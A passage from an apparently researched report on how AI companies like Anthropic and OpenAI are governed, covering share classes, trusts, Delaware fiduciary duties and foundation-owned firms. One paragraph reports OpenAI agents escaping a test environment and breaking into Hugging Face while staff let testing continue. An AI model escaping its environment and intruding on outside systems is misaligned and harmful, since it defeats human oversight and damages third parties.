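Neither remedy helps much if the company becomes desperate for money, because investors can then demand a renegotiation at any time. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if OpenAI's structure prevented it from listing at a reasonable valuation. The Foundation's control has no expiry date, but a difficult listing could open it to reconsideration, much as a renewal vote would.

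### When the founders' share at Anthropic ends

Anthropic's Class F share expires if too many founders leave. According to Libnanews, which summarised the final prospectus, the process starts when fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, or about a year and a half in total, the company takes back the share without paying for it. Other events, including the dissolution of the founders' company, can also end the share.

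Reuters, in a story published by KSL, reports that the share disappears once most of the co-founders have left, which supports the outline. Five of the seven would have to leave for fewer than three to remain. Libnanews is the only source for the exact numbers of days.

The share could last a long time. It began only with the stock market offering, which Anthropic (2026) expected to close on 20 November. If each founder has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least five have left is about 10% after ten years and 51% after twenty. A serious quarrel could make several leave together. But on this estimate the founders would probably keep their special votes well beyond the six to nine years in which Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that the dual-class advantage disappeared.

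The research on founders applies directly here because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters with a much smaller share of the equity. Anthropic chose the kind of sunset that Fisch and Solomon prefer. This sunset fits the company's argument that these particular people should be stewards of the mission, but it provides no remedy if three of them stay and steer the company badly.

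Control of the share may also become more concentrated just before it ends. The founders direct it by majority vote, so the last two founders would both have to agree. If only one remains, that founder might direct it alone for up to 540 days, unless a quorum rule or higher voting threshold in the founders' company prevents this.

Once the share is gone, Class A shareholders elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose, and they decide general matters such as mergers. The trust keeps its own appointment rights as long as its Class T share exists, as Libnanews explains. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. The founders could no longer fill three seats, and they probably could no longer dominate the committee that most likely has to approve the trust's fourth director. Their departure would strengthen both the trustees and the public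 investors, who may want very different things.

### What could end the trust's share

The Class T share appears to have no expiry date and doesn't appear to depend on a minimum number of trustees or founders. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its offering price, describes the trust's power over the board without mentioning a time limit. The share can still be ended deliberately, through an override in the trust agreement or a conversion like the one that loops found in the charter before the listing. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus also sets separate amendment rules for the Class T arrangements.

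It is defensible to set an expiry date for the founders' share and not for the trust's, because nobody can replace a founder, while a trust can find new trustees for as long as suitable people are willing to serve. But Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023, and somebody should examine an experiment's results on a set date. Anthropic could commission a public review every five years, with no power to end the trust. Investors would have much less reason to fight over a review than over a renewal vote, and the trustees would have to explain what they had done.

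### The staggered board

Once the Class F share has ended and Anthropic's board has divided into three groups, shareholders and trustees will fill the seats of one group each year. With seven seats on the board, the groups would probably have two, two and three members.

Companies once used this structure widely to discourage hostile takeovers. According to KSL's report, most major American companies have since moved to electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders on issues such as pay and strategy. Anthropic will do the opposite when its founders can no longer outvote a bidder.

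Suppose a bidder then buys most of the Class A shares. While the trust's share exists, the bidder can fill at most three of the seven seats, so the staggered terms only delay it in winning a minority of the board. If the trust's share were also gone, the staggered terms would matter much more. The bidder could win two or three seats at the first annual meeting but would have to wait until the second to gain a majority. The other directors would have about a year to negotiate, look for another buyer or persuade shareholders to change their minds.

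The same delay could work against the trustees if they then need cause to remove a director. Their four directors would be spread across the three groups, so if the trustees lost confidence in all four at once, they would have to keep at least one for about two more years.

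## Safety mandates and the duties owed to shareholders

Trustees can choose directors who care about safety, but those directors still run a company with other people's money. Investors may ask a court whether Larkfield's board was entitled to hold back a profitable pump, and the trustees and patients will want to know what they can do if the board releases a dangerous one.

### Who owes a duty to whom

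Larkfield's directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, while the trustees owe theirs to the trust's purpose. Delaware law also places a narrower duty on a controlling stockholder, one with enough votes to direct the company. A controlling stockholder must not harm the company or the other stockholders in certain ways, but does not have to act in their interests.

A director's duty comes with the office, so the three directors whom the trustees elected do not owe theirs to the trustees. Every director has a say over assets in which all the stockholders have an interest. If directors served only the people who elected them, three of Larkfield's directors would act for the trust and two for the investors, and nobody would be responsible for the company as a whole. Anthropic likewise describes directors as legally accountable to stockholders for their fiduciary duties.

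A director may share the trustees' views, and the trustees will probably choose people who do. TheWrap predicted in 2023 that Anthropic's trust-elected directors would have responsibilities to shareholders but would remember who had nominated them, and why. A director can lawfully listen to the trustees and then make up her own mind, but she would be in legal trouble if she promised them her vote in advance.

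Morley and colleagues explained that the duties of Anthropic's directors and trustees overlap a good deal because the trust's purpose mirrors the company's. Fried and Reiter accept that people in the trustees' position may owe some duties to the company, and indirectly to its investors. But they conclude that no such duty prevents these people from putting the mission ahead of profit at Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI or Anthropic.

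### What an ordinary company may do

Craigslist, the classified advertising website, is an ordinary for-profit company that offers most of its services for free. Its two main shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, wanted to keep it that way. In 2007 eBay, which owned about 28% of the shares, launched a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several defensive measures, including a "poison pill" that would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They argued that these measures would protect Craigslist's culture, even after they died.

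In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down Craigslist's poison pill. The court held that the directors had chosen a for-profit company and could not use such a defence to rule out running it for its stockholders' financial benefit. It did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. Under the business judgement rule, courts normally leave a decision alone if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. An ordinary board can therefore give up profit today if it honestly expects the company to gain later.

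Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, write that under current law, directors of ordinary companies must seek the greatest long-term value for stockholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The Delaware court had stated part of this rule in a 2024 case about Meta. A shareholder had argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage the company did to the rest of the economy, because most investors also own shares in other companies. The court dismissed the claim.

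### What a public benefit corporation may do

Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code require a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the interests of its stockholders, the interests of the people it affects and its public benefit. This requirement is very easy to meet, because directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

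In July 2026, the Court of Chancery first applied these rules to a change of control. MPower Financing, a PBC that makes student loans, was running short of cash and risked breaking its agreements with lenders. A committee of independent directors looked for alternatives and then accepted money from two existing lenders, whose stake could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. Under a 1986 ruling about the cosmetics company Revlon, directors of an ordinary company must normally seek the best price when control changes hands.

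The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they cannot pursue price alone and also balance three interests. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) went further, writing that these directors "can and must" balance. But the case did not test the law hard. Greco and Guarnera explain that the plaintiffs conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for better financial terms. The court left open whether judges in another case might ask if a board's balance fell outside a reasonable range.

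The law currently allows a PBC to put safety first but does not require it to. Section 365 requires directors to balance several interests but does not set how much weight each should have. Larkfield's directors could give patients great weight this year and very little next year, and both decisions could satisfy the section. Patients could not challenge either decision, because the directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit.

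Stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, but section 367 requires them to own enough shares. At a private company they need 2% of the total between them. At a listed one they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic was due to have 13.22 billion shares after its listing, and the offering price was $83, so 2% would have cost

0.02 × 13.22 billion × $83 ≈ $21.9 billion.

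At that price, 24,097 shares are enough to meet the $2 million test. The listing therefore cut the number of shares required by a factor of about 11,000, both for investors who think Anthropic is too cautious and for those who think it is reckless.

Shareholders who win a suit over a director's failure to balance might not receive any money. If the director has no conflict of interest, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under section 365 unless the charter provides otherwise, and Delaware companies may free their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in balancing. Larkfield's founder could strengthen her promise by writing into the charter that a failure to balance counts as disloyalty, but good directors might then be harder to recruit.

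### When trustees are controlling stockholders

Edward Lampert controlled Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, a retailer, through his investment firm. He disagreed with a plan to liquidate part of the business, so he changed the bylaws and removed two directors. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery held that this did not breach his duties, because he was responding to what the court called a "perceived threat", according to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review*.

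The decision also explained that controllers who use their votes to change the status quo owe a duty not to harm the company or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence, according to Young Conaway's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies Controlling Stockholders' Fiduciary Duties* (2024) lists what they must then show: good faith in pursuing a legitimate objective, a reasonable basis for thinking the action necessary, and a reasonable choice of means. Controllers remain free to vote against a proposal, refuse to sell their shares or not vote at all.

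The court did rule against Lampert over a later deal, finding that he had bought the company on terms unfair to the other stockholders. Conventus Law's *In re Sears* puts the damages at about $18 million.

Delaware's legislature defined "controlling stockholder" in March 2025, when it amended section 144 of the state's General Corporation Law. The definition includes anyone who holds most of the votes for electing a majority of the board, and anyone who has the right to have a majority of its own choosing elected. Larkfield's trustees qualify, although they own no ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of OpenAI's directors, also qualifies.

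It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's trust has control. The trust holds the only share that elects the four Class T directors, which suggests that it does. But if it needs a committee's consent for the fourth, as Head Topics reported, it can choose only three of the seven directors on its own. The founders' company probably has control too, since it has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Anthropic's status as a "controlled company" does not settle the question, because Nasdaq uses that category for a different purpose.

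The amended section mostly concerns deals between a company and its controller, and other transactions that give the controller a benefit the other stockholders do not share. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have such deals approved by informed, disinterested directors or by disinterested minority stockholders. Taking a company private requires both approvals. A deal that meets the section's conditions is safe from damages and from court orders to undo it.

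In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, stockholders challenged the safe harbor amendments. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the protections and their application to earlier deals in February 2026 (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). The two constitutional questions were whether the legislature had taken too much power from the Court of Chancery and whether it could cut off existing claims (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*).

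Trustees with no financial stake rarely make deals of this kind. The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed because it receives free research and staff time from the company. The trustees' most important power is voting to replace directors, which usually doesn't involve a deal, so *Sears Hometown* is probably the better guide to it. The 2025 amendments also help trustees by freeing controllers from damages for carelessness alone.

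### A six-month delay

Suppose an AI company is about to release a new model. Tests show a 2% chance that it will cause a disaster, such as a cyberattack on hospitals. Six more months of work would remove the danger but cost the company $5 billion in profit. A disaster would cost the company $100 billion and outsiders another $300 billion. The expected costs of releasing now are

- 0.02 × 100 = $2 billion for the company;
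- 0.02 × 300 = $6 billion for outsiders.

Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost an ordinary company's stockholders $5 billion and remove a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost them $100 billion. The delay would save them an expected $2 billion, so on these figures alone the board should release the model. It should delay only if the chance of disaster is above 5%, where the expected loss exceeds $5 billion. In practice the directors have a good deal of discretion, because nobody can measure such a chance precisely. They may honestly think it is 6%, or expect a disaster to bring strict new laws that would cost the company more. A court would be unlikely to second-guess them. They would be at legal risk if the minutes showed that they expected the delay to cost stockholders $3 billion overall and delayed anyway for the sake of outsiders.

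A PBC's directors can put that reason in the minutes. If they give outsiders' losses a weight of λ, as in Hart and Zingales' model, they will delay when

2 + 6λ > 5, that is, if λ > 0.5.

A board with λ = 0.6 delays the release and a board with λ = 0.4 goes ahead, and a court would probably uphold either decision. If the board counts every loss equally (λ = 1), it delays whenever the chance of disaster is above 1.25%. The PBC form therefore makes the most difference when that chance is between 1.25% and 5%, where a delay benefits society but costs stockholders money.

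Investors who object to the delay can sue if they own $2 million of the listed company's stock. They would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict or did something no sensible person would approve. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to inform themselves about all three interests and record this in the minutes. A board that had read the test report, estimated the cost and consulted an outside expert would very probably win. A director with a large holding in a rival would weaken the board's case, because the rival would gain from the delay.

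Unless a trust prevents it, the investors have a better remedy at the next annual meeting, where they can elect directors with a λ of 0.4 or zero.

The legal test for the delay stays the same when trustees elect a majority of the board, because directors owe the same duties whoever elected them. But the investors can no longer vote that majority out. They would have to wait or use whatever override the trust's documents provide.

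They might also sue the trustees as controlling stockholders. If the trustees only left their directors in place, the claim should fail, because the trustees changed nothing. If the board was about to release the model and the trustees replaced two directors to stop it, the trustees would have to meet the *Sears Hometown* test. The test report would give them a reasonable basis for acting, and a prior attempt to persuade the two directors would help show that removing them was a reasonable means.

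It is less certain that protecting outsiders is a legitimate objective. Lampert believed he was protecting the company's value, which stockholders share. A PBC's charter makes the public benefit part of the company's own purpose, so a court would probably accept protecting outsiders as a legitimate objective for a PBC, but no court appears to have decided this. The court in *Sears Hometown* also left open how it would review a controller who acts on a "clear day", when there is no particular threat. Trustees who replaced directors as a precaution, before any dangerous model existed, might face a more lenient test.

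### A release against the trustees' advice

Now suppose the trustees recommend the delay and the board releases the model anyway. Directors whom the trustees elected might do this in good faith, because their λ is 0.4 or because they think the testers exaggerated the danger. The remaining remedies are weak:

- The trustees can replace the directors they elect, and a new board can withdraw the model from the company's servers. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall them.
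- Stockholders with $2 million of shares can sue, but the protection for an informed decision to delay also covers an informed decision to release. They have a real chance only if, say, the directors never read the test report.
- People whom the model harms can sue under the ordinary law on negligence, but usually only after the harm, and they must show that the company caused it.
- A regulator can act if the release broke the law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company faces penalties under a California statute, SB 53, if it fails to follow its own published safety framework.

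The trustees of a trust like Anthropic's appear unable to bring the stockholders' lawsuit on their own. Section 367 sets eligibility by the number of shares held or their market value, and the trust owns one share, which it cannot sell and which has no economic rights. The trustees have the clearest duty to protect the purpose, but they would have to find an investor to sue with them. To avoid this, a founder could give the trustees a contractual right to challenge a release in court.

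### Four rules for conflicts

A founder who finds balancing too weak has at least three other rules to choose from.

| Rule | What the board may weigh | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | All three interests | The board |
| Priority for safety | Only the mission, on listed matters | The board, or a safety committee if there is one |
| Trustee veto | All three interests | The board or the trustees |
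| Published reasons | All three interests | The board |

Balancing works even for dangers that nobody listed in advance, and it lets a board reject a very expensive precaution against a tiny risk.

In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California required OpenAI to give safety priority. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places this rule in the company's charter. OpenAI's original restructuring plan gave the nonprofit no explicit role in safety, according to Not For Private Gain.

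In the example, this rule stops the directors from weighing the $5 billion. It also removes the conflict for directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, since their duty on safety is now the same in each role. But OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone is broader than safety. Directors could argue that a delay would deprive patients of new medicines, leave the lead to a less careful rival or cost money that the mission needs. They have to consider such harms to some extent, because otherwise even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would justify delaying forever. But this also lets them bring commercial interests back into the decision by treating them as part of the mission.

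The rule may also be legally weak, because section 365 requires a PBC's board to balance three interests, and a stockholder could argue that a charter cannot require directors to ignore one of them. The memorandum relies on section 141(a), which allows a charter to change how a board's powers work. No court appears to have ruled on this use of the section.

The larger practical problem is deciding which matters count as safety and security. By September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain. It presumably covers a decision about a model's release, but a decision to cut the testing budget or sell a model to an army is easier to describe as ordinary business.

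There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said nobody had resisted. This is encouraging, though the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

In a less encouraging case, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test environment and, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After an internal server crashed on 4 July, they patched it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Not For Private Gain is critical of OpenAI, but it raises a reasonable concern that part-time directors with no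 known staff of their own cannot follow such events. Directors cannot apply a rule about what they may weigh to decisions that never reach them.

Trustees with a veto could impose the six-month delay even if every director had a λ of zero. They would also be in a fairly safe legal position, because a controller who only withholds consent does not change the status quo. But if the charter transfers the board's own power over releases to the trustees, section 141(a) transfers the duties that come with it, and investors could hold the trustees to a director's standard. A mistaken veto would also cost the company $5 billion, and no director could correct it.

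A duty to publish reasons would not change anyone's powers, and Delaware already requires a modest version of it. Under section 366, a public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress and its own assessment of it. The charter can require more frequent reports, publication or certification by an outside party. OpenAI has promised fully public reports at least once a year.

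General reports of this kind would contain little about any one release. Larkfield's charter could go further and require the board to publish its reasons within 30 days whenever it rejects the trustees' advice on safety. The directors would know beforehand that they had to defend the decision, and stockholders could more easily tell whether the board had read the test results. But lawyers would probably make the statements as bland as possible, and the board would have to keep some details secret because they would help attackers.

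A general veto seems worse for Larkfield than a priority rule that covers a short list of serious hazards and requires published reasons for every exception. The rule would leave decisions with people who know the business while making bad ones harder to hide. An AI company has a stronger case for a veto over a few irreversible actions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

### What investors object to

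Investors will pay less for a company that may put safety ahead of their returns, which raises its cost of capital. If they expected one $5 billion delay every four years, the average cost would be $1.25 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, delays continuing forever would reduce the company's value by

1.25 ÷ 0.10 = $12.5 billion.

That is about 1.1% of Anthropic's roughly $1.1 trillion valuation at the offering price. A delay whose cost investors can estimate is cheap for a company of that size. Investors may worry more about a decision whose cost they cannot estimate. A 5% chance that trustees would destroy half the company's value would have an expected cost of about $27 billion, more than twice as much as the delay.

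Public investors have accepted the PBC form before, at companies such as Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and Lemonade, an insurer. Boston 25 News reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives more power to the board. Yet Veeva Systems, a software company, converted to a PBC in 2021 with its shareholders' approval, eight years after it listed. All of these companies are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and their missions are less likely to require an expensive pause.

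The best reply to the complaint about cost is that investors knew the terms when they bought. Anthropic calls its governance "novel" on the cover of its registration statement and refers readers to risk factors about it. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. According to The Straits Times, it also warned in its draft prospectus that such decisions could reduce the value of the Class A shares. A buyer who paid $83 after these warnings has little ground to complain about a six-month delay.

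Disclosure is a weaker answer for people who never chose the shares, such as savers whose index fund bought them automatically. Buyers also cannot learn from a prospectus what future trustees will think the purpose requires. Disclosure can also expose the company to lawsuits. If Anthropic told investors that it tested its models carefully and this was false, they might have a securities claim much stronger than any claim about how the company balanced profit against its public benefit.

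The objection about unaccountable power is harder to answer. Fried and Reiter call people like the trustees "agents without principals" and use Ben & Jerry's to show the danger. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to give independent directors power over the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would stop sales by Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely.

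One case about ice cream is weak evidence about AI, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the arrangement worked for roughly its first two decades. They would prefer to protect investors by allowing a supermajority vote to dismiss the trustees, but they concede that this would also make the trustees less able to protect the public. A priority rule with a short list of hazards would address part of the same fear without that drawback, because investors could at least see in advance which subjects might lead to a loss.

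Fried and Reiter also doubt that trustees at one or two companies do the public much good, since rivals will take the opportunities they give up. In the example, suppose a rival releases an equally dangerous model during the six months, so that the delay prevents only 30% of the expected harm to outsiders. The benefit falls to

2 + (0.3 × 6) = $3.8 billion,

which is less than the $5 billion cost, even for a board that cares about outsiders as much as about stockholders. The delay would be worthwhile again if it prevented more than half of that harm, for example because the rival's model was safer or because the rival agreed to wait as well. Trustees considering such a delay would therefore need to know almost as much about the company's competitors as about its own model.

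## What trust-controlled companies have done in practice

Investors in a company like Larkfield fear that trustees will run it badly, and patients fear that trustees will compromise on safety when it becomes expensive. Economists have compared hundreds of foundation-controlled businesses with ordinary ones, so there is a good deal of evidence on how well trustees run companies. There is much less on whether they protect safety when it is expensive, because few trustees have faced an expensive choice in public.

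### How industrial foundations work

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns or controls an operating business. The founder typically hands over the shares late in life, and under Danish law cannot take them back. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

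The directors of these foundations are in a similar position to Larkfield's trustees. Most boards choose their own successors, and a regulator can replace directors only for gross violations, not for poor results. Directors receive fixed pay averaging about $13,000 a year, a third of what directors of listed companies earn. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of Carlsberg's foundation, much as a medical academy could fill seats in Larkfield's trust.

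Standard economic theory predicts that companies controlled by a foundation will do badly. The foundation's board members have no personal financial stake in the company's profits and don't lose their seats when profits fall, and no bidder can buy a badly run company and dismiss its managers.

### Profits and share prices

In *Foundation ownership and financial performance*, Thomsen and Rose (2002) tested whether foundation-controlled companies perform worse than others, using 171 companies whose shares traded in Copenhagen throughout 1996–1999. Foundations held most of the votes in 20 of them. The study used four measures: stock returns, stock returns adjusted for risk, return on assets (profit as a percentage of total assets) and Tobin's Q (market value relative to assets). The foundation-controlled companies did not do significantly worse on any of them.

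Stock returns are a weak test. If investors know that Larkfield will earn only four-fifths as much as a rival, they will pay four-fifths as much for its shares and get the same percentage return. Tobin's Q avoids this problem, and foundation control appeared to raise it by between 1.4 and 1.7. That is an enormous effect, since the average company had a Q of 1.4, and it was only weakly significant. Two companies in the sample had values of 16.4 and 14.7. If both belonged to the foundation group, they alone would raise the average of 20 companies by about

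(16.4 + 14.7 − 2 × 1.4) ÷ 20 ≈ 1.4.

Thomsen and Rose report broadly similar results with and without extreme values, so readers can safely conclude that foundation control did no visible harm, but not that it doubled a company's value.

*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) covers more countries and a longer period. It compares 97 listed foundation-controlled companies with ordinary companies of similar size in the same industries, 296 companies in all, from 2001 to 2020. It counts a foundation as controlling if it was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes.

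| Average | Foundation-controlled | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Tobin's Q | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Share price gain, relative to the market, within five days of announcing an acquisition | 1.4% | 0.7% |

After adjusting for size, debt, age and other differences, Schröder and Thomsen estimated the gap in return on assets at 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points and the gap in Q at about 0.5. A few very highly valued companies probably account for much of the gap in Q. With a method less sensitive to extreme values, that gap shrank to between 0.07 and 0.14, and the gap in return on assets shrank to about 1.5 percentage points.

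Investors reacted slightly better to acquisitions by foundation-controlled companies than to those by other companies. This is some evidence against the common worry that, without a profit-seeking owner, managers will overpay for other businesses to enlarge their own. Foundation-controlled companies also had a larger advantage in the life sciences, Larkfield's field. Patients cannot easily judge the quality of a pump, and they may trust a company more if the people in control gain nothing by cutting corners.

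This evidence does not prove that foundations make companies more profitable. Founders rarely set up a foundation to preserve a failing business, so these companies may have been stronger from the start. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, by which time an early advantage should have faded, and that companies with older foundations did better than those with younger ones. But they do not claim a general causal effect, and they disclose funding from several industrial foundations, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's. Thomsen also wrote or co-wrote all four of the main studies described here, so a replication by researchers without these ties would be valuable.

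Hansmann and Thomsen point out a bias in the Danish comparisons. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish businesses, which then leave the stock exchange, but foundations can refuse to sell. Suppose there are ten ordinary companies and ten foundation-controlled ones, and in each group nine earn 8% on their assets and one earns 28%, for an average of 10%. If a foreign buyer takes over the best ordinary company, the ordinary group's average falls to 8%, and foundation control appears to raise returns by two percentage points. The same bias may explain part of the gap in the 2025 study.

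### Survival

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that closed or merged into another | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets financed by owners rather than lenders | 52% | 42% |
| Managers leaving per company each year | 0.13 | 0.07 |

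The foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others had 38, so the raw figures can be misleading. When Thomsen and colleagues looked only at large companies, the foundation-owned ones still closed or merged less often, but the difference was not statistically significant when they were compared with family-owned companies. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having a committed long-term owner of any kind.

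After adjusting for the number of managers, the study found fewer departures at foundation-owned companies. The unadjusted number was higher, but these companies also had more managers. Such patience helps a company with good managers, but it is less reassuring in trustees whose main power is to replace people, because they may be slow to use it.

Low debt helps explain why these companies survive, and it should also please lenders. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies. The study is based on the idea that foundation control reduces conflicts between owners and lenders.

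Some foundation-controlled companies have also failed. A 1988 Danish law let savings associations become listed banks under foundation control. Seventeen of them became stock companies, and only six survived to 2009. Critics blamed some of the failures in the financial crisis on excessive risk-taking that the foundations' directors had not stopped. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors work harder when they see themselves as heirs to a successful founder, which these banks did not have. Thomsen has since written in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that foundation ownership requires exceptional leadership and robust governance.

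### The distance between guardians and managers

Some foundations share a board and an office with the company they own. Others have separate directors, their own staff and several businesses to oversee. Hansmann and Thomsen asked whether this affects profits, using 110 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, an earlier paper from the same project, introduced the term "managerial distance" for this separation. The later version measures it with an index that gives one point for each of these features:

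- no more than two people sit on both boards;
- private investors own some of the company's shares;
- some of the company's shares trade on a stock exchange;
- the foundation owns more than one company;
- the foundation and the company have different addresses;
- the foundation's charter states a general charitable purpose.

The index has a maximum of five because it treats private and publicly traded minority shares as alternatives. Companies whose foundations scored higher earned a higher return on assets, and the result held up in several further tests. One explanation is that directors who do not run the company judge its managers more objectively. Another is that distance makes directors feel like the founder's successors, with a duty to keep the business successful. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

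On the first feature, Anthropic's trust would earn a point, but the OpenAI Foundation, with its overlapping boards, would not.

But the index measures how well a board focuses on profit. Someone guarding a safety mission also needs to learn about dangers early, and distance can make that harder. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that a small overlap between boards may keep a foundation informed. Kolter's role as an observer at OpenAI is a reasonable compromise.

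### Hershey's trustees try to sell

Good profits do not show whether trustees would sacrifice profit for their purpose. A 2002 dispute over the Hershey Company gives better evidence, although in that case the trustees wanted to give up control.

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his controlling stake in trust for a school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. By 2002 the trust had about a third of the company's equity and more than three-quarters of its votes. The trustees owed their duties to the school and its pupils and had no similar duty to the company's workers or the town. Under trust law, trustees are normally expected to spread their investments, but this trust had more than half its money in one company.

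In July 2002 the Hershey trustees announced that they were exploring a sale of the company. The share price rose by about 25% in a day. Workers and residents protested, and the state attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to the court that supervises local trusts, arguing that a sale would harm the community. In September the court issued a preliminary injunction. The trustees soon rejected an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing gum company, and abandoned the sale.

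Pennsylvania changed its law later that year. Trustees of a charitable trust must now consider an asset's special relationship to the trust's purpose, including the asset's importance as an employer in the beneficiary's community. They must also notify the attorney general before selling control of a company like Hershey.

The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick estimated in 2008 that stopping the sale of Hershey cost shareholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million that would have belonged to the trust. They saw this as evidence that foundation control is inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen object that the study covers one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares strongly outperformed the industry over the surrounding four years.

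Both sides may be right, because a takeover premium can be worth a lot to a school even if the company is doing well without a buyer. The trustees could plausibly argue that selling served the children, while the attorney general was protecting people the trust did not name as beneficiaries. His intervention kept Hershey independent, but it also shows that a public enforcer can have political reasons to act and may protect an interest other than the one the founder chose.

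Larkfield's trustees would have less reason to sell, because their share pays nothing and they have no school to support. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to Hershey's trust, since it is a charity with most of its wealth in one company. Its directors could decide, if offered enough, that cash would serve the mission better than control.

### Ben & Jerry's guardians without votes

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted to use their powers but did not control the company. Their agreement with Unilever gave them primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever took charge of finance and operations and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

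In 2022, Unilever transferred the Israeli business of its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's to the local licensee, and Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever. In August a federal judge refused to block the transfer, finding that Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December, and the licensee kept selling the ice cream.

In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking public statements about the war in Gaza. Unilever rejected these claims. In March 2025 Ben & Jerry's also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove the ice cream maker's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported its social mission. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the dispute. Magnum then limited service on Ben & Jerry's independent board to nine years, which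 made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other members ineligible.

If trustees had held a share that elected most of Ben & Jerry's directors, like the trust share at Larkfield, those directors could have kept Stever, published the statements and refused to adopt the term limit. Unilever, rather than the board, would then have had to go to court. Because the independent board had only a contract, it had to sue to enforce its powers, and it lost time even where it might have been right.

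Voting shares would have given the trustees votes in Ben & Jerry's but not in Unilever, which controlled much of the money and distribution. If another Unilever company held the rights to the brand in Israel, the trustees could not have stopped that company from transferring them. A founder who sells to a large group should therefore make sure that the trust-controlled company owns its trademarks and other essential property.

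More votes would not have made the directors' decision on Israel wiser either. Trustees with a controlling share could have made the same decision with fewer obstacles.

Full legal control may not be enough to keep a company to a public purpose. OpenAI's board had that control when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but it took him back within days. AIG's trustees replaced most of the company's board, but they were protecting the Treasury's investment and did not have to choose between a public mission and profit. No case here shows trustees using a controlling share to impose a large financial loss for the public's benefit and then keeping their control.

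### How well the evidence fits AI companies

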